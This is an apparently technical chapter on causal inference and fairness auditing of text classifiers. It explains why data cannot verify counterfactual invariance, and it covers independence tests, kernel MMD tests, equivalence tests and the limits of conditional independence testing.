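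The same problem arises in graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1973 the university admitted about 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The difference largely disappeared within departments, and the researchers who analysed the figures concluded that the committees had not discriminated. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues re-examine that inference in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025). They first assume, as in most earlier analyses, that nothing unobserved affects both an applicant's choice of department and the decision. They call admissions counterfactually fair if changing an applicant's sex while holding the department constant would never change the decision.

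Under these assumptions, Bhadane and colleagues prove that fair processes can produce every pattern of data in which admission is independent of sex within each department. Unfair processes can produce such data too. In their example, each admission decision is the exclusive-or of a coin toss, the applicant's sex and the department. Each department admits half of its men and half of its women, but changing any applicant's sex would reverse the decision. Equal rates within departments therefore leave the question of fairness "undecidable", in their word, although unequal rates would have shown unfairness.

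### Running the model does not reveal the pairs

It may seem that the auditor could narrow the range by running f, since they can do so on any text.

With an unlimited corpus and no confounding, the auditor knows how often critics would write each possible text about a comedy, how often they would write it about a romance, and what f predicts for it. But the auditor does not know which romance review the critic behind a given comedy review would have written instead. The agreement rate depends on that pairing, and running f cannot reveal it because f acts only after the critic has written the text.

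The steady and switching processes can even share a corpus word for word. Sort the actual reviews into four piles by genre and by the label f gives them. Then generate new critics as follows:

1. Draw the critic's type, using any shares that fit the observed rates.
2. Draw one comedy review and one romance review at random from the piles that match the type. A critic who follows Z, for example, gets a positive comedy review and a negative romance review.
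3. Toss a coin for the genre and publish only the review of that genre.

Each text appears in the published corpus as often as it did in the original, whichever shares the first step uses. For both comedies and romances, a share q of the published reviews still comes from the positive pile and the rest from the negative pile. So an auditor who read every review, and not only the labels, still could not tell the processes apart. The agreement rate could be anything from |1 − 2q| to 1.

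Fawkes and Evans state the corresponding result for a known function. If f is not constant, no independences imply that it is counterfactually invariant, and if it has two possible outputs, no independences bound its agreement rate. Constant functions are an exception because a model that labels every text positive is invariant however the texts arise. Kallus proves a similar limit for treatments. When the treatments differ, data determine the share of people harmed only if, among people with the same recorded characteristics, at least one treatment always has the same outcome. With equal rates, f would have to give every review in such a group the same label.

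An auditor can also settle the pairing by accident, through the form of a statistical model. Suppose each review has a warmth score, f labels scores above zero positive, and the scores follow the same bell curve around zero for both genres. A natural model has the form

warmth := effect of genre + U

where U is the critic's temperament. Fitted to these data, it gives an effect of zero, so each critic would be equally warm about either genre and the agreement rate would be 1. But the data fit another model just as well, in which warmth is U for a comedy and −U for a romance. In that model every prediction flips and the agreement rate is 0. The two models correspond to De Lara's two models of a drug trial, and adding noise to an effect, as the first one does, always keeps people in the same order. An auditor who reported perfect invariance on the strength of the first equation would be reporting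 its plus sign, which they chose before seeing any reviews.

### More reviews and random assignment

Collecting more reviews makes the lower limit on the agreement rate more precise, but doesn't determine the rate itself. Suppose the auditor somehow knows that the two rates are equal, and 90 of the first 100 reviews are positive. The usual 95% confidence interval for q runs from about 84% to 96%, so the lower limit on the agreement rate could be anywhere from 68% to 92%. With a million reviews and the same proportion of positives, the auditor would know that the limit is within about 0.1 percentage points of 80%. Even with a billion more reviews, the agreement rate could still be anywhere from that limit to 100%.

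Balke and Pearl distinguish estimation from identification. Estimation concerns how well a finite sample reveals the distribution of the data, and identification concerns whether that distribution, once known, settles the question. The steady process gives every possible corpus the same probability as the switching process does, so no corpus, however large, can favour one over the other.

A larger sample can still refute invariance by revealing a difference between q₁ and q₀ that a small sample would miss. A record of each critic's taste can also refute it, as in the exclusive-or example. But more reviews with the same recorded variables cannot distinguish the steady process from the switching one.

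Assigning the films by experiment does not help either, because randomisation removes confounding and this setting has none. An experimenter who tossed a coin for every critic would find the same q₁ and q₀, and so the same three equations. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, bound the share of people who would show an effect with the cause and not without it, which here is the share c of critics who follow Z. With experimental data, c lies between the larger of 0 and q₁ − q₀ and the smaller of q₁ and 1 − q₀, and observational data without confounding give the same bounds.

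When critics normally choose their own films, an experiment that assigns films by coin flip can provide evidence that observation alone does not. Suppose f labels 90% of reviews of each genre positive in the experiment, but 100% when the critics choose. If genre never changed a prediction, the way films were assigned could not affect the predictions, and the overall figure would be 90% in both cases. Comparing the two datasets therefore refutes invariance, although each is consistent with it on its own.

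Mueller and Pearl, whose drug example this adapts, also describe the reverse case. Suppose that, when critics choose, every comedy review is negative and every romance review positive. Then no critic is of the type "follows Z", since such a critic would have written a positive comedy review or a negative romance review. If the coin-toss experiment also gives equal rates for the two genres, the types "opposes Z" and "follows Z" must be equally common, so both are absent and f is counterfactually invariant. This inference needs an experiment, an extreme pattern in the critics' choices, and the assumption that a critic writes the same review about an assigned film as about a chosen one. Without confounding, the critics' own choices produce the same rates as the coin, so comparing the two sets of data adds nothing.

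## How far the impossibility extends

The steady and switching processes are only one example, so they cannot show how common the problem is. General theorems show that it arises for almost every process, though it is debatable how far a result about "almost every" process applies to the way people actually write.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The broadest result is the causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues. It covers every acyclic structural causal model with finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many values. A text of limited length can be one of these variables because there are finitely many such texts.

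The theorem states that for almost every true model of a process, no level collapses to a lower one. Imagining collapses to doing if every model that matches the true one on all questions about doing also matches it on all counterfactual questions. If this collapse held, a researcher could work out the counterfactuals from any model that matched the results of every possible experiment, even if its equations were wrong.

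"Almost every" here means all except a set of zero volume. A model assigns a probability to each counterfactual event, and these probabilities can serve as the coordinates of a point. The points for all possible models fill a solid region, and the points for models where a collapse occurs have zero volume within it, just as a line has zero area within a square. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution would therefore have a collapse with probability 0. A smooth distribution is roughly one that does not concentrate probability on particular points, lines or surfaces.

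The impossibility has exceptions. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each patient receives a treatment, and all treated patients recover while no untreated patients do. We then know what would have happened to each patient under the other assignment. Similarly, if f labelled every comedy review positive and every romance review negative in a randomised experiment, its agreement rate would have to be 0.

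Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that answering questions at one level requires knowledge from that level or a higher one. This rules out any general method for turning a corpus, or even a complete set of experiments, into counterfactual answers. Some counterfactual questions can still be answered, since unequal rates in an experiment refute invariance. Causal inference also remains possible when data are combined with assumptions, an approach the rest of their chapter covers.

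### How the proof works

The proof has one part for each step up the hierarchy. The first part shows that observational data never determine the effects of every intervention. If the observed variables are associated, we can build a second model in which a single hidden cause produces all of them and none affects another. This model produces the same observational data, but intervening on one variable no longer changes the others. If the variables are not associated, we can add an effect that does not show up in the data.

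It is harder to show that experiments cannot determine counterfactuals, because most changes to a model's equations would also change the result of some experiment. The proof works by taking two settings of the noise under which some variable would respond differently, and swapping those responses with a small probability. Each response stays as common as before, so every experiment gives the same results, but individuals now have different combinations of responses. The exchange that turned steady critics into switching ones was a swap of this kind. The proof shows that a similar swap is possible in any model whose variables have a non-trivial relationship.

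Three models from the chapter show both gaps. In each, T is 1 if the patient receives a treatment, R is 1 if the patient survives, and U₁ and U₂ are independent fair coin flips.

- No effect: T := U₁ and R := U₂.
- Hidden benefit: T := 1 if the two coins match, and 0 otherwise. R := U₁, except that a treated patient with U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1 survives.
- Reversal: T := U₁. R := U₂ for treated patients and 1 − U₂ for untreated ones.

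| | No effect | Hidden benefit | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival among patients who were treated | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Survival among patients who were not treated | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Survival if everyone were treated | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Survival if nobody were treated | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that a treated patient who died would have survived untreated | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the hidden-benefit model, the patients whom the treatment would save never receive it, because their coins do not match. The records therefore look as if the treatment did nothing, and only an experiment would reveal the benefit. No experiment can distinguish the no-effect model from the reversal model, even though, among the patients who took the treatment and died, it killed none in the first model and all in the second.

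### Assumptions that no experiment can verify

The causal hierarchy theorem shows that experiments almost never settle every counterfactual question, but invariance might still be among the questions they do settle. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) closes this gap by proving the result for particular quantities. Two of these correspond to c and r, the shares of critics who follow Z and who oppose it. Experiments fix the difference between c and r, so if c can vary, r must vary by the same amount, and the agreement rate, 1 − c − r, varies too.

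This holds whenever f labels some of the actual romance reviews positive and others negative, and would also have given both labels if the same critics had reviewed comedies instead. Most useful classifiers would meet these conditions.

Ibeling and Icard also connect the problem to a general theory of which hypotheses statistics can verify. They call a hypothesis verifiable if there is a series of tests, on larger and larger samples, whose chance of accepting the hypothesis never exceeds a fixed limit if it is false and approaches 1 if it is true.

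By this standard, researchers can verify that two variables are dependent, because a real association eventually shows up as the sample grows. They cannot verify that the variables are independent, because an association could always be too weak to detect at the current sample size. In general, a hypothesis is verifiable exactly when it is open in the mathematical sense, meaning that if it holds for one distribution, it also holds for all sufficiently similar ones. The hypothesis that two rates differ is open, but the hypothesis that they are equal is not, because the slightest change can make it false.

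Ibeling and Icard prove that the experimental results that would settle all counterfactuals form a meagre set. A meagre set is a union of countably many pieces, and for each piece, every open region contains a smaller open region that does not overlap the piece. The set therefore contains no open region, and nobody could verify that the true process lies in any part of it. This holds even for a researcher who can run every conceivable experiment at every step and knows the order in which the variables arise.

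Observations and experiments therefore cannot verify any assumption strong enough to derive arbitrary counterfactuals from them. For example, an auditor might assume monotonicity, which rules out critics who oppose Z. More data could refute this assumption but not verify it.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in image classifiers, even though classifiers are much easier to experiment on than critics. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, they trained networks on 60,000 images of handwritten digits in which ink colour tracked the size of the number. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind, but when the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks disagreed with labels based on shape for 26% of the edits. More images of the original kind would not have revealed this, because colour and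 shape always corresponded in them. The researchers prove that, for problems like this one, a learner with only observational data has a minimum worst-case error under intervention that does not shrink to zero as the data grow.

Their remedy is to list candidate explanations of a network's behaviour and run interventions until the surviving candidates agree about every remaining intervention within a chosen distance of the original image. This took 13.6 edits per image on average. The resulting certificates are sound only if the true explanation is among the candidates. When a network bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, certificates could be invalid without any sign of it. Running 20 extra random interventions exposed 69% of these invalid certificates. The method also requires rerunning the same system in the same state, so it would work on f but not on a critic.

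### Knowing the whole causal graph

Even a complete and correct causal graph would not let an auditor settle whether a model is counterfactually invariant. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, prove this for the individual-level measures behind counterfactual fairness, even when there is no hidden confounding. If the protected attribute affects the decision through at least one intermediate variable, observational data cannot determine the attribute's effect on an individual, or even its average effect among people with the same attribute and intermediate variables. For a text model, the text is the intermediate variable, since the attribute affects the text and the text affects the prediction.

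The paper's example is a startup that sets salaries according to performance. Let G be 1 for men and 0 for women, and let U and V be independent draws from a bell curve centered at zero. The units are arbitrary.

Performance := −G + U

Salary := G + performance + V

Women perform one unit better on average, but a biased executive adds one unit to men's salaries. The two effects cancel, so nobody's salary would change if their gender were different. The salaries are counterfactually fair even though the executive discriminates.

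Replacing U with −U in the performance equation for men only leaves the distribution of men's performance unchanged, because the bell curve is symmetric. The data and the graph are also unchanged. A woman with U = 0.5 has a performance of 0.5 and a salary of 0.5 + V. Under the original equations, she would have had a performance of −0.5 as a man, and the extra unit would have brought her salary back to 0.5 + V. Under the new equations, however, her performance as a man would have been −1.5 and her salary −0.5 + V, one unit lower.

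The two models have the same salary equation and differ only in how performance arises. So even an auditor who knew exactly how the company turns gender and performance into pay could not tell whether the salaries are fair. For the same reason, knowing f is not enough.

Plečko and Bareinboim show that, under their standard assumptions, data and a causal graph are enough to identify some weaker measures: the average effect of the attribute in the whole population, among people with a given attribute, and within groups defined by background variables such as age. Identification generally fails when the groups depend on something the attribute affects, unless the graph has no path that could carry the effect. Kusner and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring the full structural model, which Plečko and Bareinboim say takes assumptions "orders of magnitude stronger" than those needed to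 draw a graph.

Experiments cannot verify some fairness measures either. *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (2023) considers principal fairness, under which people who would respond to a treatment in the same way must have the same chance of receiving it, whatever their protected attribute. Checking this requires knowing how each person would fare both with and without the treatment, and the paper proves that neither observational nor experimental data can identify principal fairness.

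### Are models that pass the tests likely to be invariant?

Fawkes and Evans argue that passing every relevant independence test does not even make invariance likely, let alone prove it. They prove that, among discrete models satisfying the independences that invariance implies, the invariant ones have measure zero.

We can picture this result using the four types of critic. Their shares n, a, c and r add up to 1, so each process is a point in a triangular pyramid with one corner for each type. Genre and prediction are independent only if c = r, which holds on a triangular slice through the pyramid. Invariance requires both c and r to be 0, which holds only on one edge of that slice. An edge has no area, so a point chosen at random from the slice has probability 0 of lying on it.

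The general proof relies on the fact that a polynomial is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. In a discrete model, the agreement rate is a sum of probabilities of noise values, and the independences are polynomial equations in those probabilities. Fawkes and Evans describe the models that pass the tests with a set of free parameters, so that the gap between the agreement rate and 1 is a ratio of polynomials in these parameters. The switching process passes the tests and has a nonzero gap, so the gap is not zero everywhere and must be positive for almost all models that pass.

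Fawkes and Evans's Proposition 4.6 shows that, in almost all discrete models, a function f is counterfactually invariant only if it uses no variable that the attribute affects. If the attribute affects every variable available to f, the only invariant functions are constant ones, such as a classifier that labels everything positive.

1. Suppose f depends on a variable D that Z affects. Then D has two values between which the output of f changes while its other inputs stay fixed.
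2. Construct a model in which changing Z switches D between these two values and leaves the other inputs alone. In this model, f is not invariant.
3. Since f is not invariant in every model, the fact about polynomials implies that it is invariant only in a set of models with measure zero.
4. There are finitely many possible functions f. Combining finitely many sets of measure zero gives another set of measure zero, so in almost every model no function of this kind is invariant.

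We can see this more directly by treating the whole text as one variable. A structural causal model then assigns a probability to every pair of texts that the same critic would write, one about a romance and the other about a comedy. Almost every such model gives every pair a positive probability. Unless f is constant, it gives different labels to the two texts in some pairs, so changing the genre has a positive probability of changing the prediction.

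Some models do escape. In an example from Fawkes and Evans, Z is a fair coin flip and the next variable is

X := 2Z + N

where N is another fair coin flip. Let f depend only on whether X is even. Changing Z adds or subtracts 2, which never turns an even number into an odd one, so f is counterfactually invariant even though it depends on a variable that Z affects. Fawkes and Evans use the example to show that invariance does not require any arrow on the path Z → X → f(X) to be missing. We could think of X as the number of jokes in a review, with every critic making exactly two more about a comedy than about a romance.

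This invariance is fragile. If one critic in a thousand added three jokes instead of two, f would no longer be invariant, although its agreement rate would still be 99.9%. The invariance also cannot be detected from the data. If N became 1 − N whenever Z is 1, the comedy reviews would still contain two or three jokes with equal probability, so the corpus would look the same, but every prediction would change with the genre.

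### What measure zero says about real writing

A theorem that holds for all models outside a set of measure zero may not cover real writing processes, which are not drawn at random from all possible models. In almost all possible models, a critic who writes a thoughtful review of a comedy might, with some probability, have written a cake recipe if the film had been a romance. Real critics are much more constrained. Their habits and knowledge stay the same whatever they review, and many pairs of texts would never come from the same person.

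The impossibility also depends on the choice of variables. Suppose a shoe review contains a comment on the product and the customer's shoe size, and the customer's sentiment does not affect the size. If we treat the whole review as a single variable that depends on sentiment, a function that returns the size is almost never invariant. The same function is invariant in every model whose graph has separate variables for the comment and the size, with no arrow from sentiment to size. Veitch and colleagues' theory assumes that the text has a part like this, which the attribute does not affect. Only when everything in the text depends on the attribute does Proposition 4.6 imply that this part is constant.

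Splitting the text still leaves the auditor with an assumption that the corpus cannot verify. Leaving out the arrow from sentiment to size means assuming that every customer would have reported the same size in a different mood, which is itself an invariance claim about part of the text. Disappointed customers might be more likely to mention their size, for instance because the shoes did not fit. If size and sentiment were associated and nothing else explained it, the auditor would have to restore the arrow, but finding no association would not prove that the arrow is absent.

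The measure-zero result also applies only to exact invariance. If we choose points uniformly at random from the triangular slice, about 2% have an agreement rate of at least 99%, and 19% have a rate of at least 90%. So if an auditor would accept a model that changes one prediction in a hundred, the acceptable cases do not have probability 0. These percentages depend on the uniform choice, though, and there is no particular reason to think that real processes are spread evenly over the slice.

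A similar dispute surrounds faithfulness, which researchers often assume when inferring causal graphs from data. Under this assumption, every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph, not from effects that happen to cancel out. A common defence, based on a 1995 result by Christopher Meek, is that for any given graph, discrete and Gaussian models violate faithfulness only on a set of measure zero. Fawkes and Evans point out that their own theorem has the same form but is a reason not to infer invariance from independence.

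The two arguments can support opposite conclusions from the same data. Suppose f labels comedies and romances positive at equal rates, and there is no confounding. Someone who assumes faithfulness would argue that if genre affected the predictions, the rates would be equal only by coincidence, when c = r, which has measure zero in the whole pyramid. They would conclude that genre has no effect and f is invariant. Fawkes and Evans consider only the slice where the rates are already equal, and within it invariance has measure zero.

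Both calculations are correct, but they start from different assumptions about what is possible. Someone who gives a 50% prior probability to "genre has no effect" and spreads the rest smoothly over the pyramid will become increasingly confident of invariance as equal rates persist in a growing corpus, but someone who spreads all of their probability smoothly over the slice never will. The corpus can't be used to decide between these starting points, because it fits the steady and switching processes equally well.

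Starting inside the slice makes most sense when something has pushed the rates together. If a developer trained f to give both genres the same rate, equal rates are no coincidence and provide little evidence about whether genre affects individual predictions. The argument from faithfulness is stronger if nobody tried to equalise the rates.

Ibeling and Icard note that critics object to measure-theoretic arguments because they depend on a chosen measure, so some prefer topological arguments, which need a suitable topology instead. Ibeling and Icard add that "not all 'small' subsets are the same" and that excluding one rather than another needs further justification. The argument that invariance cannot be verified from a corpus needs no claim about rarity, because it requires only that a non-invariant process could produce the same data. This is true even if the real process is invariant.

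### Should anyone ask questions that data cannot answer?

One response is to stop asking about counterfactuals. In a much-discussed article, *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2000) objected that nobody can observe counterfactual outcomes or check the assumptions made about them, although the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. Dawid considered counterfactuals unnecessary and potentially misleading for predicting the effects of an action. Shafer (2001), in *Comments on "Estimating Causal Effects" by Maldonado and Greenland*, also rejected counterfactuals as a foundation for causal inference.

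Dawid proposed a principle called Jeffreys's Law, which says that two models should lead to the same inferences if no observation can distinguish them. For the critics, this would mean asking only questions that have the same answer under the steady and switching processes. An auditor could still ask what share of reviews f would label positive if every film were a comedy, but not whether a particular review's label would have changed.

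Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replied that counterfactuals have as much empirical content as scientific laws. Ohm's law, for example, gives the voltage a resistor would have had at a different current, although nobody can pass two currents through it at once. Pearl also defended a question that Dawid had used to illustrate the difficulty: "My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?" Pearl argued that if the answer matters, it must affect some future decision, and the success of that decision can test it. Researchers could follow people through many headaches and see whether those who recovered after taking aspirin for one headache were more likely than average to benefit from it later.

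This test requires people to stay the same from one headache to the next, which Pearl considered testable in principle. For film critics, it would work to the extent that a stable trait, such as a taste for comedies, explains how they respond to genre. An editor could assign each critic many films of both genres and would soon see which critics switch. The test would work less well if the response depended on a passing mood or an idea that came to the critic while writing, because those do not recur. Some important questions also concern the past rather than the future. A rejected job applicant may want to know whether a different gender would have changed that one decision, even if the employer never makes another.

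Pearl also disputed the claim that nobody can check counterfactual assumptions. For example, comparing experimental data with data from people who chose their own treatment can show that monotonicity is false. This is compatible with Ibeling and Icard's theorem, because data can sometimes refute an assumption even if they cannot verify it. Dawid is therefore right that data alone cannot confirm such assumptions, but his warning goes too far if it means that data have no bearing on them.

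This exchange reflected a disagreement about method. Pearl distinguished a pragmatic empiricist, who asks only testable questions but may use any theory to answer them, from a dogmatic one, who wants every term in the theory to be observable. Pearl argued that the dogmatic standard would require us to give up negative numbers. Dawid later developed a framework based on decision theory. More than twenty years after the first exchange, Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, described this framework as compatible in many respects with causal graphs.

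Pearl and Dawid disagree more about counterfactuals in general than about the auditor's corpus. Pearl wrote that if Dawid wanted only to ensure identifiability, all causal analysts would welcome his proposal. Neither would conclude from equal rates alone that the model is invariant. Under Dawid's principle, the auditor would drop the question, while Pearl would look for assumptions or new experiments that could answer it.

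## The independences that invariance implies, and what testing them shows

A corpus cannot confirm that a model is counterfactually invariant, but it can provide evidence against invariance. If f is invariant and the assumed causal graph is right, certain independences between f(X) and Z must hold in the data, and which ones depends on how the texts and labels came about. An auditor can test these independences without any counterfactual texts.

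### Dividing the text

Veitch and colleagues derive these independences by dividing the text into three parts according to how each relates to the attribute and the label. In product reviews, where Z is sentiment and Y is whether shoppers found the review helpful, the parts might be as follows.

- The unaffected part does not depend on Z, but it may affect Y. An example is a description of how the shoes fasten.
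- The irrelevant part may depend on Z, but it does not affect Y. Exclamation marks might belong here.
- The shared part depends on Z and also affects Y. Enthusiastic customers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which help shoppers more.

The auditor does not have to find these parts in any review. By definition, f is counterfactually invariant exactly when its prediction depends only on the unaffected part. Veitch and colleagues prove that such a part exists whenever Z is discrete, though it may contain nothing useful. If the unaffected part is independent of Z, an invariant model's predictions must be too, so the auditor only needs to look at the paths between Z and the unaffected part.

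### Three causal structures

In anti-causal data, the label affects the text. Suppose f predicts a film's star rating Y from a review, and Z is the genre. Genre and rating may be associated because fans of romantic comedies rate all films more generously than horror fans do, or because of how someone selected the films. The paths are:

- Z ← audience → Y → unaffected part
- Z → inclusion in the corpus ← Y → unaffected part
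- Z → shared part ← Y → unaffected part

On each path, Y is the middle node of a chain or a fork, so conditioning on Y blocks the path. An invariant model's predictions are therefore independent of genre given the rating.

In causal-direction data, the text affects the label, as when shoppers read a review and then vote on it. If there is confounding but no selection, the paths are:

- Z ← product type → Y ← unaffected part
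- Z → shared part → Y ← unaffected part

Here Y is a collider and blocks both paths unless one conditions on it. An invariant model's predictions are therefore independent of sentiment across the whole corpus.

Selection changes this. Suppose a shop hides every negative review that shoppers did not find helpful. Half of all reviews describe the fit of the shoes, whatever their sentiment. Shoppers find 80% of those reviews helpful, and 20% of the others. A model that predicts "helpful" exactly when a review describes the fit is invariant to sentiment. Yet it would predict "helpful" for 50% of the positive reviews and for 80% of the negative reviews that remain. The open path is

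Z → inclusion in the corpus ← Y ← unaffected part

and conditioning on Y blocks it. Among the helpful reviews, the model predicts "helpful" for 80% of the positive ones and 80% of the negative ones.

If the shared part also affects the votes, Y is a collider, and conditioning on it opens a path between Z and the unaffected part of the text. Suppose praise made reviews longer and length made them more helpful. Negative reviews would then be shorter, so those voted helpful would be more likely to describe the fit, and an invariant model could fail the test. Veitch and colleagues therefore assume that the association is "purely spurious", meaning that once we know Z and the unaffected part, the rest of the text carries no more information about Y. They also assume that there is no confounding, since a common cause of Z and Y would open a similar path. Under both assumptions, an invariant model's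 predictions are independent of Z given Y.

### Any valid adjustment set provides a test

In all three structures, nothing outside the text affects both Z and the unaffected part, except through the label. Veitch and colleagues call these restrictive structures the main limitation of their paper. A book review and a shoe review, for example, differ in much more than sentiment, so product type would violate this assumption.

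Fawkes and Evans give a more general rule that uses valid adjustment sets. A set of observed variables S is a valid adjustment set if averaging over its groups gives the effect of an intervention:

P(f(X(z)) = y) = Σ_s P(f(X) = y | S = s, Z = z) × P(S = s)

If f is counterfactually invariant, f(X) is independent of Z given every such set. The proof for film reviews, with Z = 1 for a comedy and Z = 0 for a romance, takes four steps.

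1. Take the comedy reviews in one group S = s. Their actual texts are X(1), so the share that f labels positive is the share for X(1).
2. Since f is invariant, it would have labelled the same share positive if these critics had reviewed romances.
3. Since S accounts for the confounding, that hypothetical share equals the share for the critics in the same group who actually reviewed romances.
4. The shares for actual comedies and actual romances in the group are therefore equal.

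The third step requires f(X(0)) to be independent of the actual genre within each group. The averaging equation does not guarantee this, because a difference in one group could offset a difference in another. The independence does hold for sets that satisfy the graphical criterion below.

Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins (2012), in *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects*, gave a complete criterion for finding valid sets from a graph. For Z and f(X), it has two conditions. S must block every path between them except the directed paths, whose arrows all point from Z towards f(X). S must also exclude every variable that comes after Z on one of those directed paths, and everything that such a variable affects.

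Consider a graph that Veitch and colleagues' theorem does not cover. A newspaper influences which films its critics review and also sets a house style. Studios influence both the genre of a film and its rating Y, which in turn affects the review. The paths that need blocking are:

- Z ← newspaper → text → f(X)
- Z ← studio → Y → text → f(X)

The newspaper and the rating together form a valid set, so an invariant model's predictions must be independent of genre among reviews with the same newspaper and rating. Both variables are needed, because conditioning on the rating alone would leave the first path open, and conditioning on the newspaper alone would leave the second open. The auditor should not also condition on review length, which genre may affect, or the number of readers' comments, which the text affects.

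The three earlier independences are special cases of this rule. With selection, however, the graph has to show the parts of the text separately, because if the text were a single variable, the helpfulness votes would be an effect of something on the path from Z to f(X), and the criterion would exclude them.

A graph can have several valid sets, and each provides another chance to refute invariance. In the exclusive-or example, conditioning on the critic's taste refutes invariance even though the overall rates are equal.

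### What a passed test establishes

Passing the test does establish something, provided that the graph is right. If W is a valid adjustment set, independence given W is equivalent to distributional invariance given W, a result of Fawkes and Evans mentioned earlier. To see why, take a group of comedy reviews with W = w, for which distributional invariance requires

P(f(X(1)) = y | W = w, Z = 1) = P(f(X(0)) = y | W = w, Z = 1)

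The left side is the share of these reviews to which f actually gives label y. Because W is a valid adjustment set, the right side does not change if we replace the critics who reviewed comedies with those who reviewed romances. It then becomes the share of actual romance reviews that get label y. The requirement is now

P(f(X) = y | W = w, Z = 1) = P(f(X) = y | W = w, Z = 0)

which is the independence. The same argument works for romances. With the right graph and unlimited data, the auditor could therefore confirm that a change of genre would leave the share of positive predictions in each group unchanged.

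This equivalence does not extend to every W. Suppose f predicts "helpful" for every long review, and W is the length of the actual review. W then determines the prediction, and distributional invariance given the prediction is the same as counterfactual invariance. Fawkes and Evans use a construction like this to show that, when W contains a variable that Z affects and that influences the prediction, no further independences can establish distributional invariance or bound how far f departs from it.

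If the causal graph is right, failing the independence test shows that a model is not counterfactually invariant, but passing it does not show that the model is invariant. Veitch and colleagues give two reasons. One is that invariance concerns individual texts, whereas the independence concerns distributions. They note that equal distributions of f(X) under do(Z = z) and do(Z = z') would also imply the independence, although this is weaker than invariance. (When the test conditions on the label, the distributions must be equal for each value of the label, or a rise in f(X) among well-rated films could offset a fall among badly rated ones.) The other reason is that f(X) can be independent of Z even when Z affects it, for example because the corpus lacks some values of Z or the graph omits a common cause of Z and X. A broader corpus or a better graph could fix the second problem, but not the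 first.

### Running the test

To test an independence, the auditor compares the outputs of f for different values of Z within each group defined by S. Veitch and colleagues measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, define it as the largest gap between the average values of a function under two distributions, over a certain class of functions. It can also be calculated from a kernel, a formula that scores how similar two outputs are:

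MMD² = average similarity of two comedy outputs + average similarity of two romance outputs − 2 × average similarity of a comedy output and a romance output

If the two distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is 0.

The table shows invented results for two models on 1,000 film reviews. The data are anti-causal, so the auditor compares genres among films with the same rating.

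| Rating | Genre | Reviews | Positive labels, model A | Positive labels, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Comedy | 400 | 360 (90%) | 360 (90%) |
| Good | Romance | 100 | 90 (90%) | 80 (80%) |
| Bad | Comedy | 100 | 10 (10%) | 20 (20%) |
| Bad | Romance | 400 | 40 (10%) | 40 (10%) |

Suppose the similarity is 1 if two labels match and 0 if they differ. Among films with good ratings, model B gives two randomly chosen comedies the same label with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The probability is 0.68 for two romances and 0.74 for a comedy and a romance. MMD² is therefore 0.82 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.74 = 0.02, which is twice the square of the 10-point difference. It is also 0.02 among films with bad ratings. For model A, MMD² is 0 in both groups.

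The auditor then needs to know how large an MMD chance alone could produce. They can, for example, shuffle the genres among reviews with the same rating, recalculate the MMD, and repeat this thousands of times. Well under one in a hundred shuffles would produce differences as large as model B's, so model B fails. If the graph is right and these shares reflect the whole population, changing the genre would alter at least 10% of model B's predictions in each rating group.

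Model A passes, but its agreement rate within each rating group could be anywhere from 80% to 100%, which are the limits for equal rates of 90% or 10%. Model A also labels 74% of all comedies and 26% of all romances positive. This difference comes entirely from its ability to predict the ratings, because most of the comedies in the corpus have good ratings.

When a model outputs a score instead of a label, whether the MMD detects a difference can depend on the kernel. Suppose every comedy scores 0.5, while half of the romances score 0.1 and the other half 0.9. A linear kernel compares only the averages, which are equal, so the MMD is 0. A Gaussian kernel, whose value falls smoothly as two scores move apart, detects the difference and gives an MMD² of about 0.35 with a width of 0.4. Liu and Gandy use characteristic kernels like this one, for which the MMD is 0 only if the distributions are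 identical.

Small groups make a pass even less informative. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 80% at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about 200 reviews of each genre in the group. With 20 of each, the test would usually miss that difference. Liu and Gandy point out that the test may therefore fail to reject equality only because there is too little data. But with a very large sample, the test will reject almost any real model, because even a difference of a tenth of a percentage point becomes significant.

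An equivalence test addresses both problems. The auditor first decides how large a difference would matter, say 5 percentage points, and assumes that the true difference is at least that large unless the data rule it out. Model A would fail this test even though its shares in the sample are identical, because with 400 comedies and 100 romances in a rating group, the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5.5 to +5.5 points. It would pass with ten times as many reviews and the same shares.

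Liu and Gandy extend this approach to whole distributions by setting the margin in terms of the MMD. One version of their test relies on a normal approximation, which can produce too many false findings of equivalence when the margin is small. Another uses resampling, which controls these errors better but needs more data to find equivalence. With either version, the auditor would learn that the independence approximately holds, but still wouldn't know whether the model is counterfactually invariant.

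### When the conditioning variable is continuous

The comparison in the table is simple because a rating has few possible values. If S contains something continuous, such as a critic's average past score to many decimal places, hardly any two reviews share the same value, so the auditor has no group within which to compare genres.

*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that this problem has no general solution. If a test wrongly reports dependence at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which the conditional independence holds, then it has at most a 5% chance of detecting any given dependence, however strong the dependence and however large the sample. The result still holds when the prediction and the attribute are discrete, because the difficulty comes from the conditioning variable.

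*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the reason with an artificial example. Two quantities each equal the thirtieth decimal place of S plus independent noise. They look strongly associated, and S looks irrelevant, but they are independent given the exact value of S. Shah and Peters show that for every real conditional dependence, there is a case of this kind that a given test cannot distinguish from it. The test must therefore either report a dependence where there is none or miss the real one.

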